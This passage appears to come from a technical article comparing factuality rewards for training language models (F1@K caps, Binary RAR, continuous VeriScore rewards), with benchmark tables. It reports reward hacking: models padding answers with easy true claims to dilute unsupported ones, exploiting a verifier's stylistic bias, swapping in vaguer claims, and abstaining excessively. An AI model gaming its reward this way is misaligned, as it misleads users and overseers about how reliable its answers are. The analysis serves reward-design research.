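| Twelve models, including five versions of FAITH | 5 | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.022 |
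| Ten models | 14 | 0.398 | 0.430 | 0.032 |
| Nine models | 20 | 0.371 | 0.399 | 0.028 |
| Six runs | 23 | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.025 |
| One model | 29 | 0.331 | 0.347 | 0.016 |

FAITH answers in a few words, so its five versions lower the median. On Alpaca-Fact, the untrained model's score fell from 0.684 to 0.574 as K rose from 7 to 24. Changing K moved scores by more than the gap between any two methods that write long answers. The trained model stayed ahead of the untrained one, but its lead at K = 14 was twice its lead at K = 29.

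If F1@K is the reward, K should stay fixed during training. Recalculating it from the model's own answers could create a loop in which longer answers raise the median and therefore the cap, making still longer answers worthwhile.

### A single verdict on the whole answer

An all-or-nothing reward has no count to inflate. The best-tested example is the main reward from Chen, Asai and colleagues, which they call Binary RAR, for "retrieval-augmented reward". It works like this:

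1. Before training, GPT-4.1 selects prompts from real user conversations whose answers contain checkable facts. The program searches Google with an existing answer to each prompt and saves up to ten web pages. It drops prompts with fewer than three.
2. During training, the model writes eight answers to each prompt.
3. For each answer, a keyword search picks passages from the saved pages, and a verifier, Qwen3-32B, gives 0 if any part of the answer contradicts them and 1 otherwise.
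4. GRPO compares the eight rewards and updates the model. A "KL penalty" discourages it from moving far from the original model.

The verifier doesn't count omissions or harmless background information as errors. Harmless filler therefore leaves the reward unchanged, whether it is 0 or 1. The model gains nothing by adding filler and risks introducing a contradiction. But the reward doesn't discourage harmless filler that the model already writes.

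The team compared this with a continuous reward based on VeriScore, which appears to be just the share of supported claims. The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect claims in long answers, or of incorrect answers to short questions. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length.

| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | Continuous reward | Binary RAR |
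|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| Hallucination rate, WildHallucination (long answers) | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Hallucination rate, PopQA (short answers) | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Hallucination rate, GPQA (multiple choice) | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| AlpacaEval | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |

Relative to the untrained model, the AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4% with Binary RAR and by 22.8% with the continuous reward. The continuous run was half as long because the team stopped it early to prevent further damage. The gap was narrower with the smaller Qwen3-4B, whose score rose by 3% with Binary RAR and fell by 8% with the continuous reward.

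This is good evidence that the share of claims that are supported makes a poor reward on its own, but weaker evidence against continuous rewards in general. In Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' ablation, rewarding precision alone also lowered the win rate, and adding a relevance term restored it. Binary RAR's main comparison doesn't include a continuous reward with such a term.

Padding can still raise a binary score if the score depends on the share of claims that are supported. The team also tried giving 1 or 0 depending on whether VeriScore passed 0.5, and the quality of the answers fell. One reason may be that the model diluted unsupported claims with easy true ones. If 7 of an answer's 15 claims are supported, its share is 0.47 and it gets 0, but adding two supported filler claims raises the share to 0.53 and the reward to 1. In another version, the verifier rated factuality from 0 to 10,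 and the model learned to exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles.

### Whether the answers stay informative

With Binary RAR, biographies lost more than half their claims but almost none of their correct ones. Answers on AlpacaEval also became shorter, yet the win rate, unadjusted for length, barely changed, from 59.4% to 59.3%. Judges often favor longer answers, so this suggests the missing text added little for the reader. The team didn't count irrelevant claims, so some of the remaining correct claims could still be filler.

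On short questions, the model learned to abstain, declining 55% of PopQA questions. Its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22% to 40%. When the prompt required a guess, overall accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training hadn't made the model less able to answer.

The reward does not encourage informative answers, and every added claim risks a contradiction. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being contradicted, an answer with 20 claims passes 67% of the time and an answer with one claim passes 98% of the time. The KL penalty counteracts this pressure toward short answers. In an ablation, a penalty weight of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, while 0.003 prevented them. The main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 without this problem, so the ablation probably used Qwen3-4B, and the right weight seems to depend on the model.

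Wang and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward, which led to many refusals, fails an answer for any unsupported claim. Binary RAR is more lenient because it fails an answer only for a contradiction, which is much rarer. In VeriScore's human annotation, 55% of claims were supported and 2.8% were contradicted. At those rates, and assuming independent claims, a ten-claim answer would pass 75% of the time under the contradiction rule and 0.3% of the time under the support rule.

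The pressure to avoid risk can also lead a model to pad by substitution, replacing specific claims with vaguer ones. This makes a contradiction less likely without shortening the answer, so neither the reward nor the KL penalty does much to discourage it. On biographies the model mostly deleted claims instead, but a designer should check for vaguer wording as well as shorter answers.

### A second comparison of the two rewards

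*Only Say What You Know* trained five models with each type of reward, as baselines for its own method. Its continuous reward includes the detail term and a relevance term, which makes it a stronger baseline. The table gives F1@K in percent, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Continuous reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
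| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, and neither is consistently ahead. But this may be because training changed some of the models very little. Qwen3-8B's biography precision went from 30.7% to 29.7% with the continuous reward and 29.6% with Binary RAR. In the original study, Binary RAR raised the same model's biography precision by 30 points. The studies used different training questions and scoring methods, and researchers may tune a baseline less carefully than their own method.

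For Llama-3.1-8B, average recall rose from 67.7% to 80.6% with the continuous reward and to 81.0% with Binary RAR, while precision stayed close to 63% with both. Binary RAR gives no credit for extra claims, so a reward for volume can't explain why recall rose under it. Both Llama models also went through an extra supervised stage that taught them to reason before answering, and that stage may explain most of the gain under both rewards.

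One result does fit the expected trade-off. On Factory-Hard, Qwen3-8B had 57% precision and 84% recall with the continuous reward, compared with 68% precision and 73% recall with Binary RAR. The other four models had no such gap on Factory-Hard, so this one could be due to chance. We can't tell from these scores which reward leads to more padding.

### Comparing the three defenses

| Defense | Padding it stops | Padding it leaves | New failure it invites |
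|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per claim | Claims less likely to pass than the cost requires | Safe generalities, easy off-topic facts and repeats, at full price | The model drops difficult but relevant claims |
| Cap on recall | Most of the gain from volume once S reaches K | Filler below K, and filler above K that dilutes errors | Useful detail beyond K earns little, and results depend on K |
| Binary RAR | Filler added to dilute errors or raise a count | Harmless filler the model already writes, vague substitutes and invented detail that contradicts nothing | Short answers and refusals |
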